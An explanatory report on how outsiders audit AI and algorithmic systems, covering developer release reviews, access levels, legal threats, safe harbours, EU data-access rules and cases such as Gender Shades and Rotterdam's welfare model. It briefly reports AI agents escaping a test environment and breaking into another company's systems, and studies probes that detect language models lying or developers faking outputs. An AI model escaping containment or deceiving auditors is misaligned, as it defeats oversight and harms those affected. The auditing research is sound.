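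Some evidence suggests that the board committee uses its power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, quotes testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. Kolter said the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. The public learned of these requests from the trial rather than from a release report.

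A serious finding does not always block a release. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model was the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In response, OpenAI required stronger safeguards for release.

OpenAI has also moved some checks earlier. It paused training and evaluation of its strongest models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. Ideally these would be safety cases, evidence-based arguments about risk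 like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but the company called that standard an aspiration. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a required review before a model moves from research to use by staff, another before public release, and a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

Outsiders can compare these documents with one another and test whether a released model behaves as its developer reported, but they can seldom check the release decision. A published policy does not show how often leaders rejected the advisory group's advice, whether anyone loosened a criterion after seeing a result, or what a safety case left out. Models that only staff use are even harder to track. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets Californian and European law, applies to publicly released models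 but to internal ones only in some cases.

Some outside evaluators now have more access to developers' models and internal information. The companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shared their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information, then approved which of that information METR could disclose. OpenAI has since admitted four outside groups to a pilot scheme, though NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the access much more restricted than the "employee level" Altman had promised. A developer could make its reviews easier to check without revealing secrets by publishing how many releases its reviewers advised against and how many of those went ahead.

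## How outsiders get access to a system

Twitter's researchers could examine the cropping model from inside and trace part of the problem to its design, while the users who first complained could see only the previews. Most outside auditors start with as little access as those users, and the questions they can answer depend on how much more access they get.

| Route | What it shows | What it costs | What it misses |
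|---|---|---|---|
| Public queries | Responses to inputs the auditor chooses | Usage fees, and usually an account | What real users ask; the cause of a response |
| Scraping | Public pages and posts, in bulk | Programming, and legal risk if the site forbids it | Private or personalised content |
| Simulated accounts | How a platform treats users who differ in one chosen way | Time to build believable accounts, which the platform may ban | How real people behave |
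| Data donated by users | What real people saw | Recruiting volunteers and protecting their privacy | Everyone who did not volunteer |
| Personal-data requests | What an organisation holds about one person | Little money, but weeks or months of waiting | The model, and other people's data |
| Freedom-of-information requests | Documents, code and sometimes the model itself | Often a long dispute | Most private companies |
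| Vetted-researcher access | A platform's non-public data | A long application and strict data security | Smaller services and many journalists |
| Contracts | Internal models, documents and staff | Some independence | Whatever the contract excludes |

### Collecting evidence without the company's help

An auditor who can query a system can run paired tests on it, but may not learn which part of the product produced an answer. When a chatbot declines a request, a filter may have blocked it, the model may have refused it, or the interface may have cut off the answer, as Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Developers also control who can query their systems, since most leading models require an account.

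Social media posts are often public, so auditors can collect them in bulk. According to Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, Twitter became the most studied platform because it let researchers download data through an open interface. The company, now called X, ended free access in 2023, and many research projects lost their data source.

To study what a platform recommends to a particular person, which scraped posts do not show, auditors can create accounts that differ only in, say, their stated age, have them watch the same videos and compare the advertisements they receive. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, recommend such tests because the firms that platforms hire for their yearly EU audits mostly check documents and procedures. They cite a study in which TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on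 similar videos" for 34 percent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never posted a comment. An auditor who relied on the platform's explanations would have missed the error. The result of a simulated test can depend on small choices, such as how long each session lasts, so auditors need to repeat it with different settings.

Volunteers can donate data from a system's real use. They may install a browser extension that copies the posts or advertisements they see, or ask an organisation for their own records, as European data protection law allows. In the German project OpenSCHUFA, people requested their files from the credit bureau Schufa and passed them on for analysis. Journalists found that Schufa had rated some people as higher risks although their files contained nothing negative. The files contained scores but not the formula behind them. People who volunteer for such a project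 may also differ from everyone else.

### A records request in Rotterdam

Freedom-of-information laws mainly cover public bodies, but they can give outsiders much more material than a public interface does. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to score its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients for risk of fraud and help decide whom to investigate. Lighthouse Reports asked the city for the system. Other European agencies had refused to release comparable material, but Rotterdam released the code and, after further argument, the model itself. The reporters also obtained training data and technical documents, and published their findings with WIRED in 2023.

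Rotterdam's model used 315 details about each person, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' impressions of how people presented themselves. With their own copy of the model, the reporters could score as many invented people as they liked and change one detail at a time, without the city knowing what they were testing. Women, parents, younger people and people who struggled with Dutch tended to get higher scores. Hartmann and colleagues cite Rotterdam as a case of bias against immigrants.

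Having the model was not enough to calculate false positive rates. A higher score is not in itself a mistake, so an auditor also needs reliable records of who had broken the rules. The training data came from past investigations, with the same risk of bias as in Amsterdam. The request also came too late to protect anyone from the model, since the city had stopped using it in 2021 after its own audit office criticised it.

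In Amsterdam, city staff ran the same newsroom's tests. This protected residents' privacy, but the reporters had to trust the staff of the organisation they were investigating.

### The case against relying on outputs alone

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access:

- **Black-box access** lets auditors send inputs and see outputs.
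- **Grey-box access** adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word.
- **White-box access** covers everything inside the model. Auditors can see its weights, the numbers set by training, and its activations, the values it calculates while handling an input. They can also train it further.
- **Outside-the-box access** covers the model's history and use, including training data, documents and the developer's own test results. Help from the developer's staff is also useful here, since they can explain undocumented choices.

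Casper and colleagues object to black-box audits mainly because nobody can try every possible input. A clean result shows only that the inputs the auditors tried did not trigger a failure. Auditors who can see inside the model can use software to calculate which small changes to an input would bring the model closer to failing. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way, first working on an open model, whose weights anyone can download, and then using the attacks on the closed ones. The example supports white-box methods, but it also shows that outsiders can sometimes find serious faults in a closed model without seeing inside it.

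Developers often train a model to refuse harmful requests, which may hide an ability without removing it. Further training on a few harmful examples can bring the ability back. An auditor who can only send questions may never discover this, which matters if the weights could leak or customers can retrain the model.

Evidence from inside a model can also help auditors rule a problem out. Black-box tests can turn up examples of a chatbot pandering to its users' politics, but a failure to find any proves little. If nobody could tell from the model's activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the chatbot treats them alike. Casper and colleagues concede that methods for interpreting activations are still imperfect. Three of them worked at Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI models and would benefit from deeper access.

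Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call black-box access the necessary minimum. It provides direct evidence of how the actual system behaves, works with any type of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. In their view, whether auditors need deeper access depends on the audit. This position is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument, but a legislator who followed Cen and Alur would want a reason before requiring a company to open its model.

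### Secrets, privacy and security

Companies object that deeper access could reveal trade secrets, expose personal data or let someone steal the model. In 2021 Google told EU legislators that there would "always be better methods" of checking an AI system than direct access to its source code. Ordinary queries carry risks too. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which people used them to extract training data and copy a model's abilities.

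Casper and colleagues propose several safeguards for outside access. Auditors could write and test their analysis on a mock version of the model, then send it to the developer's servers and get back the results but not the weights. For fuller access, they could work in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Confidentiality agreements could bind them as they bind financial auditors. Casper and colleagues also note that developers already trust secrets to employees whom competitors regularly try to hire.

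These precedents are reasonable, but researchers have not yet designed an interface that is both flexible and secure. Some combinations of internal values would let an auditor reconstruct the weights even if the company never shared them. The proposed safeguards also protect the model more than they protect the people whose records or conversations an auditor might see.

Some contracts already put evaluators inside AI companies. *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (Neely, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave company hardware, office space and internal tools to six people from the non-profit METR. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, and it decides what falls into each category. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

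An earlier METR investigation had narrower terms. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact any non-public information. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes wider doubts about such evaluators' independence.

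### How much access an auditor needs

Goyal and colleagues tested whether auditors could make up for poor access with more data or computing power. They trained a small neural network called a probe to act as the auditor. They varied the probe's level of access to the target model, the number of queries or transcripts it had, and its size, which was a proxy for computing power. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. Higher levels added the numerical scores behind the answer, then the model's hidden layers, the intermediate stages of its calculation, starting with the one nearest the output.

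**Fairness gaps.** The probe had to estimate the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. On a scale from 0 to 1, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small effect of access makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the information the auditor needs.

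**Altered responses.** An auditor who relies on outputs has to trust that they are genuine. In another simulation, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The developer chose a similar input that produced the opposite prediction with about the same confidence, so the false answer looked plausible.

Goyal and colleagues measured detection with AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen altered response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.50 is no better than guessing.

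With only the model's predictions, the probe scored about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries. Adding the numerical score behind each prediction raised this by 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06 and the one nearest the input 0.05, but the layer between them added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input probably retains traces of the question the model really received. More queries helped only up to about 100 per model.

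The last test covered lies by language models and used four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In the training transcripts, the model had an instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction.

| Average AUROC for detecting lies | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
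|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

An auditor with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer did slightly better than one with 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers. Each further layer raised the score by 0.01 or less. From the text alone, the probe scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's Gemma, so a rule about access based on one model might not suit another. For Mistral's model, unlike the others, enough extra transcripts could make up for the missing hidden layers.

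The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not seen in training. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one of the new tests, a model under pressure chose a different answer from the one it gave in neutral conditions. The probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47 on this test, about the same as guessing. More training data often made these results slightly worse. The probes may have learned to recognise signs of the instruction to deceive, which would not help with lies that arise in other ways.

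These were simulated audits with known answers. The classifiers in the fairness and altered-response tests had only five inputs each, far fewer than most real products. To train the fairness probe, Goyal and colleagues needed more than 1,000 models whose gaps they knew, while a real auditor usually has one model with an unknown gap. They also plotted the best of 64 runs for each combination of resources, which shows what was possible rather than what an auditor should expect. A better method might achieve more with the same resources, though. The study did not vary access to weights, training data or documents, so it does not test much of Casper and colleagues' case.

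Even so, the results are a good reason to match auditors' access to the question they are trying to answer. A regulator that wants to compare selection rates should first ask for more data. If it suspects a company of faking its answers, it needs to see inside the model or collect responses the company cannot intercept.

### When companies threaten auditors

Auditing a system through its public website can also bring legal trouble. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the American anti-hacking law, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. Many websites' terms of service ban fake accounts and scraping, so researchers feared that breaking those terms could be a crime.

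In 2016 a group that included Christian Sandvig, who co-wrote "Auditing Algorithms", sued the US government over the risk of prosecution under the anti-hacking law. The researchers wanted to test websites for discrimination using fictitious accounts. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge in Washington ruled that breaking a website's terms did not by itself violate that law, and dismissed the case because the planned research would not be a crime. Other courts did not have to follow the decision because it came from a trial court.

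The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he could use for work. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the law covers people who enter parts of a computer that are closed to them, not those who misuse information they are allowed to see. This helps auditors who break a rule about how they may use a site. But the Court did not decide whether a contract can close off part of a computer or whether that requires a technical barrier, such as a password.

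Neither decision stops a company from suing for breach of contract or closing a researcher's account. Volunteers for New York University's Ad Observatory installed a browser extension that copied the advertisements they saw on Facebook. Facebook demanded in 2020 that the project stop, and in August 2021 it disabled the researchers' accounts, which also cut off their access to its advertising archive. Facebook said the extension collected data about people who had not consented, and cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. The researchers denied collecting private users' data. A commission official then wrote to Facebook that the settlement did not bar exceptions for good-faith research.

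AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit, collected posts from the Instagram feeds of about 1,500 volunteers. Its analysis suggested that Instagram favoured pictures of people showing more skin. In 2021 Facebook, which owned Instagram, told the group that the project broke Instagram's terms and data protection law. AlgorithmWatch said it deleted data from users who had not volunteered as soon as it received it, but it ended the project because it feared a lawsuit it could not afford. Facebook denied threatening to sue.

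Facebook raised a real privacy issue, since one person's feed contains other people's posts. But the company was also deciding whether researchers could keep investigating it. Because of the cost of a court case, AlgorithmWatch never got a ruling on whether Facebook was right.

### The proposal for a safe harbour

Auditors of general-purpose models face similar risks. Longpre and colleagues knew of account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended one of these colleagues, the artist Reid Southen, who was investigating whether its image generator reproduced copyrighted images. Other researchers told the team that fear of suspension led them to study safer topics or share findings only with friends. These accounts came from informal conversations with people who had chosen to do such research, so they do not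 show how common the problem is.

The paper asks companies to make two commitments:

1. **A legal safe harbour.** The company promises not to sue good-faith researchers under the anti-hacking law or the part of copyright law that bans bypassing technical locks. It waives terms of service that would forbid the research.
2. **A technical safe harbour.** The company tries not to suspend researchers' accounts, offers an appeal if it does, and restores accounts that it suspended wrongly. Universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers, so that the company does not choose its own critics.

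In return, researchers would avoid harming users, respect their privacy and report flaws promptly. They would keep a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and publication would have to stay within the law.

Longpre and colleagues argue that protection should depend on what a person has done, so that a criminal could not get it just by claiming to do research. Anyone who broke the rules would lose protection, and the company should not be the only judge of good faith. Their proposal would not protect researchers from prosecution, which could matter when they test whether an image generator produces illegal pictures. Governments would have to provide that protection. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), the lawyer Harley Geiger said that legal protections for security testing also needed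 to cover research on problems such as bias and toxic output.

Companies have adopted only parts of this. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its existing protection for security researchers to "academic model safety research", though the scope remained unclear. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection. The next month, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) proposed a standard form for reporting flaws and a centre that would send each report to every company affected, since several companies' products can share the same flaw.

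In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that connects businesses with security researchers, released a safe harbour that its customers can adopt. Adopters promise not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to relax restrictive terms, and to support researchers if someone else brings a claim. The protection covers only systems the adopter owns or controls. HackerOne names Anthropic as a customer in its announcement but does not name any company that has adopted the safe harbour.

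Large developers still set many of the conditions for access themselves. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that OpenAI selects the members of its network of outside testers and decides which projects they get. Under its disclosure policy, Anthropic protects people who test solely to find a reportable vulnerability and asks them to coordinate with the company before publishing. Under its *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since November 12, Anthropic can suspend or terminate access if it suspects a violation.

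### Researchers' rights under Article 40

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives some researchers a legal right to data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10 percent of its population. The research must concern "systemic risks", such as illegal content or harm to elections, fundamental rights or children. The Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, explains the two routes to access in *Vetted Researcher Data Access*.

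Researchers, including those at non-profit groups, apply directly to the platform for data that are already public, such as posts in a searchable library. For non-public data, a national regulator must first vet the researcher. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose the project's funding. The request must be no broader than the research requires, and the researcher must keep the data secure and publish the results free of charge.

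The Commission's detailed rules for the non-public route took effect in October 2025. They created a common online portal for applications and require platforms to publish catalogues of the data they hold. The regulator in the country where the platform is based makes the final decision on each application. For most large platforms, that country is Ireland. If the regulator approves a request, the platform has 15 days to ask for changes on the grounds that it does not have the data or that sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets. A platform that asks for changes must propose another way to meet the request.

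Researchers had obtained little data through the EU's Digital Services Act by September 16, 2026, according to a talk the researcher Katrin Weller gave that day, summarised in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). Nearly eleven months after the rules on non-public data took effect, regulators had not approved any requests for it. They were questioning applicants over several rounds, and anyone who wanted to compare platforms had to apply separately for each one. The data catalogues were superficial, so researchers had to guess what to ask for. Few applications for public data had succeeded either, partly because platforms disagreed about what counts as public. Weller advised researchers to keep using scraping and donated data as well.

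The Commission can force a platform to cooperate by fining it up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Peers (2026), *Digital Services Act*. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. In July 2026 it accepted X's plan to comply and gave the company six months, until January 2027, to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE* (2026).

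Article 40 now covers at least one AI product. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list as a search engine, because the Act has no category for large AI services. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the EU's separate AI Act gives researchers and civil society groups no comparable right to data or models. They also want journalists and non-profits to have access to platforms' non-public data. Outsiders who want to examine a city's welfare model, such as Rotterdam's, still depend mainly on freedom-of-information law if they cannot persuade the city to cooperate.

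## How researchers, journalists and consumer groups publish findings and get a response

Before a company, a regulator or a court acts on an outsider's finding, it will want to know whether the finding is right. A careful auditor therefore takes several steps after getting a result:

1. **Replicate it.** The auditor repeats the test on another day or with other data, and keeps dated screenshots and raw outputs in case the company changes the system.
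2. **Notify the company.** The auditor sends the finding, enough of the method to reproduce it, and a publication date.
3. **Allow a reply.** The company may spot a mistake or supply a fact that only it knows. Readers should see its answer next to the finding.
4. **Publish the methods and data.** ProPublica released the data behind its COMPAS study, which is how Barenstein could find the mistake in its two-year samples.
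5. **Test again.** A company can announce a repair that does not work, or that works only for the cases in the first test.

### Private notice or public naming

Security researchers follow a routine called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. They report a flaw to the company in private, give it time to repair the product, and then publish. The delay protects users, because criminals could exploit an unrepaired flaw. There is usually less reason to delay publishing findings of bias. Knowing that a product makes more mistakes on dark-skinned faces doesn't help anyone break into it, and those mistakes continue while the auditor waits. A few weeks' notice is still worthwhile, since it lets the company check the result.

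Contacting a company privately can also lead it to cooperate, as the maker of the hospital software did. But Obermeyer and colleagues did not name the product in their paper, and New York's regulators stepped in only after news reports had identified it. Advance notice also gives a hostile company time to threaten a lawsuit or close the auditor's accounts.

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) argue that auditors should name several competitors at once rather than just one, because if one improves its product, the others come under pressure to follow. Naming companies also lets the public know which ones to press. Their evidence comes from Gender Shades, an audit that notified companies privately and also named them publicly.

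### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested software that guesses from a photograph whether a person is male or female. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++, sold this software as a service to other developers. Existing sets of test photos contained too few darker-skinned women to show how well the software worked for them. They made up 4.4 percent of the people in IJB-A, a US government benchmark.

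The researchers built their own set of photos from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because many of their politicians are women and their populations differ in skin colour. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers counted the first three types as lighter and the rest as darker. They inferred gender from names, titles and appearance, and used only two categories because the products did.

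They ran the photos through the three products in April and May 2017. The table gives the percentage of each group that each product misclassified.

| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Overall, the products were right 88 to 94 percent of the time, so a company that quoted only its total could have sounded reassuring. (The paper labels these error rates "1-PPV", or one minus precision, but the figures fit the share of each group misclassified.)

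Poor photographs could have explained part of the gap, because the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore analysed the South African portraits separately, since these were consistent and showed people of many skin types. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8 percent of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else. The researchers did not attribute the errors to skin colour alone, because face shape, or the ways women in different places wear their hair and make-up, might also have contributed.

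### The re-audit

On December 19, 2017, the researchers sent the three companies the paper with the companies' names removed. The New York Times reported the results on February 9, 2018, and two weeks later the researchers presented them at a conference and named the companies. IBM released a new version 66 days after the researchers sent the paper, and Microsoft and Megvii did so after about six months.

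Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on August 21, 2018, using the same photographs. They added products from Amazon, which was promoting its face recognition to police, and Kairos, a small firm that had responded publicly to the first audit, Gender Shades. The table shows the gap between the highest and lowest group error rates for each product.

| Company | Named in Gender Shades | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
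|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 points |

The new versions improved most for darker-skinned women. The named companies' error rates for this group fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and overall accuracy also improved.

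IBM had reported an error rate of 3.46 percent for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97 percent. IBM had counted only the answers to which its software assigned a confidence of at least 99 percent, whereas the auditors counted every answer. Both figures can be correct, but a developer who uses every answer will see an error rate close to the second.

### Did naming the companies cause the improvement?

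In 2018, Amazon and Kairos had results much like those of the named companies in 2017. IBM and Microsoft also mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their new versions. Together these facts make it likely that the audit prompted the repairs. *Can AI be Auditable?* goes further and presents the case as a plain example of outside scrutiny leading to fairer systems.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, though, because nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, and they may have improved as fast as the first three companies from a worse start, or not at all. The auditors picked those three partly for their market share, and large companies with many researchers may fix their products quickly with or without publicity. Five companies are also too few to average out such differences.

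Even if the audit caused the change, the three companies may not have been responding to the public naming. They also received a private warning and a detailed account of what was wrong. IBM's new version was ready early enough for Buolamwini to present its results when she released the audit, so IBM had probably begun work before the newspapers named it, though it may have hurried because it knew publication was coming. To separate these effects, an auditor could test a dozen companies, notify all of them, publicly name six chosen at random, and then test all twelve again.

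The companies could also have tuned their products to the test. The auditors had not shared their photo set with anyone by August 2018, but the portraits were on parliamentary websites and the paper explained how to assemble them. Publishing everything makes an audit easy to check, but it also makes it easy for companies to train on the test photos. Keeping some of the photos secret for the second round is a reasonable compromise.

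### Amazon's objections and the police moratoriums

Amazon rejected the findings about its product, Rekognition. It said that guessing a person's gender was a different task from matching a face to a database, that the auditors had used an outdated version, and that it advised police to rely only on matches with at least 99 percent confidence.

Amazon was right that the tasks differ and that an error rate measured on one does not apply to the other. But the US standards institute NIST later found large racial gaps in the error rates of matching software too, though Amazon had not submitted its product to that test. The advice about confidence would protect people only if police followed it.

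Amazon updated its product after the audit. After *Actionable Auditing*, *Saving Face* (2020) tested several facial analysis tasks and found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps in gender classification, the task on which auditors had publicly tested them. This adds to the evidence that public audits change products, but it also suggests that the companies mainly fixed what the auditors had measured. A buyer who read that the bias problem was solved could still have bought software that did badly on another task.

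IBM caused a different problem when it tried to make its software more accurate. It built the Diversity in Faces dataset from photos that people had posted on Flickr, without asking their permission to use their faces this way.

In June 2020, during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd, IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its software for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until there was a federal law. By then, campaigners had been citing the Gender Shades audit for two years, in a letter from Amazon shareholders and in letters from Kamala Harris, then a senator, to federal agencies. The audit gave campaigners evidence, but the companies acted when they did because of the protests. Many campaigners also objected to surveillance itself, and accuracy tests could not resolve that objection, since software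 that recognises everyone equally well is still a means of surveillance.

### The Markup's mortgage investigation

Microsoft or IBM could have rebuilt the Gender Shades test and checked the result. In mortgage lending, the companies had information that the auditors lacked, and they made this their main defence.

American lenders must report most mortgage applications to the federal government, which publishes part of the data. In 2018 the journalist Emmanuel Martinez reported large racial gaps in loan denials. Lenders replied that the public data lacked applicants' credit scores and their ratios of debt to income and of loan size to property value. The government then began publishing the two ratios. *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data* (Martinez, 2021) describes how the news organisation The Markup tested whether these ratios explained the gaps.

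The reporters started with more than 17 million applications from 2019 and kept about 2.4 million that the lender had either approved and funded or denied. These were for "conventional" loans, which the government does not insure, to buy a home the applicant would live in. The reporters used logistic regression, a method that estimates how one characteristic is related to a yes-or-no outcome when the others are held equal. The Markup described its model as having 17 factors. One was race, and the other 16 were controls, including income, debts, loan amount, property value, neighbourhood and type of lender.

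| Applicants | Denial compared with similar white applicants |
|---|---|
| Black | 1.8 times |
| Native American | 1.7 times |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 1.5 times |
| Latino | 1.4 times |

The Markup wrote that lenders were 1.8 times "as likely" to deny Black applicants as similar white applicants, but logistic regression compares odds, the number of people denied for each person approved. If lenders denied 10 percent of white applicants, odds 1.8 times as high would mean they denied 16.7 percent of similar Black applicants, which is 1.67 times the white rate. The difference between 1.8 and 1.67 is small, but it grows as denials become more common.

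The gap was wider in some places, such as Chicago, where the figure for Black applicants was 2.5. The reporters also ran the model on the largest lenders and named seven that were at least twice as likely to deny Black applicants, Latino applicants or both.

Before publishing, they had outside experts review the method, then sent it to four trade groups and the findings to the seven lenders. All seven said they followed the law. Fairway Independent Mortgage said its own analysis, which controlled for credit, found no significant racial gap. Movement Mortgage also cited an internal analysis but gave no specifics.

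The trade groups objected that the data still lacked credit scores and that the reporters had left out government-backed loans, which help people with weaker credit. In its *MBA Statement on The Markup’s ‘Flawed Analysis’ of Mortgage Lending*, the Mortgage Bankers Association accused the reporters of "pre-determined conclusions" and said regulators did not consider such data sufficient to assess fair lending. According to The Markup, none of the groups pointed to an error in the calculations.

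The missing credit scores matter because the median score of white applicants was nearly 60 points higher than that of Black applicants, so some of the measured gap must reflect differences in credit. Martinez answered that the federal consumer finance bureau, which has the scores, still found higher denial rates for people of colour after accounting for them. The Federal Reserve economists Neil Bhutta, Aurel Hizmo and Daniel Ringo later used the confidential data and found that applicants' measurable risk explained most of the disparity, leaving a gap of 1 to 2 percentage points.

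Lenders had suggested that the two newly published measures might explain the disparity, and The Markup showed that they did not. But it went too far in calling the applicants "similarly qualified". It also blamed a "secret bias" in mortgage-approval algorithms in its headline, although the public data record only the lender's final decision, not what the approval software recommended.

The story still reached people with power over lenders. The Associated Press distributed it, and more than 250 outlets published it, by The Markup's count. Two months later, the US attorney general, Merrick Garland, promised stronger enforcement of fair-lending law at an event where officials cited the investigation (The Markup, *Markup Investigation Cited by Officials in Announcing New Mortgage Discrimination Enforcement*, 2021). Minnesota's attorney general warned lenders that they could face investigation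 if they did not examine their standards (The Markup, *Legislators, Regulators Call for Additional Scrutiny of Mortgage Lending Industry*, 2021). This response was useful even though no lender had announced a change to its approvals, because regulators can demand the credit scores that reporters could not get.

### The Instacart price test

Consumer groups have members who can help with tests that need many people acting at once. In September 2025, Consumer Reports, the think tank Groundwork Collaborative and the journalism non-profit More Perfect Union tested whether Instacart, an American grocery delivery service, showed different shoppers different prices. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes five tests, each covering one branch of the supermarket Safeway or the retailer Target. Staff guided volunteers, mostly over video calls, who all put the same 18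 to 20 items in their online baskets and took screenshots of the prices.

The groups received data from 437 people and could use 193 submissions. Many of the others had missing screenshots or the wrong size of a product. In the usable data:

- 74 percent of the items had more than one price.
- For those items, the highest price was on average 13 percent above the lowest, and at most 23 percent above it.
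- A dozen eggs at one Safeway in Washington had five prices, from $3.99 to $4.79.
- The same basket at a Safeway in Seattle cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93.

The volunteers were not typical Americans, and more than half of the submissions were unusable, which makes the percentages less certain. These problems hardly affect the main finding, since two people who see different prices for the same eggs at the same moment are enough to establish that shoppers are shown different prices.

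The most quoted figure, a cost of about $1,200 a year for a family of four, is much less reliable. The groups took an average difference of about 7 percent between the cheapest and most expensive baskets and applied it to Instacart's estimate of a family's yearly spending. (The totals they list for the five shops give an average nearer 6 percent.) The calculation assumes that a family always gets the most expensive basket. If Instacart assigned prices at random in each test, the same family would sometimes get the cheapest, and a test on a single day cannot show how often.

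The groups also checked whether prices varied with shoppers' age, race, gender or income, and found no meaningful differences. That fits Instacart's statement that it assigned shoppers at random, although a test of 193 people across five shops could not detect a small effect. In a later rebuttal, Instacart denied critics' claim that it set prices using personal information, a claim the test did not support.

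The groups had asked the companies for comment in October and November, and the replies improved the report. Instacart first said that retailers set their own prices on its platform. After Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart and did not share prices with it, Instacart acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices and added a charge, and that it had been testing how large the charge should be. It said those tests had ended, leaving the volunteers' September screenshots as evidence of them. Safeway, Costco and Kroger did not answer questions about the experiments. A smaller check with 88 volunteers in November had found similar price differences at Costco and Kroger.

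The groups published their findings on December 9, 2025, and Consumer Reports (2025) launched a petition asking the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general to investigate. Within two weeks, at least 12 members of Congress had written to Instacart or the commission, and Reuters had reported that the commission was investigating. On December 22, Instacart announced that it was ending all item price tests immediately and conceded that it had fallen short of some customers' expectations.

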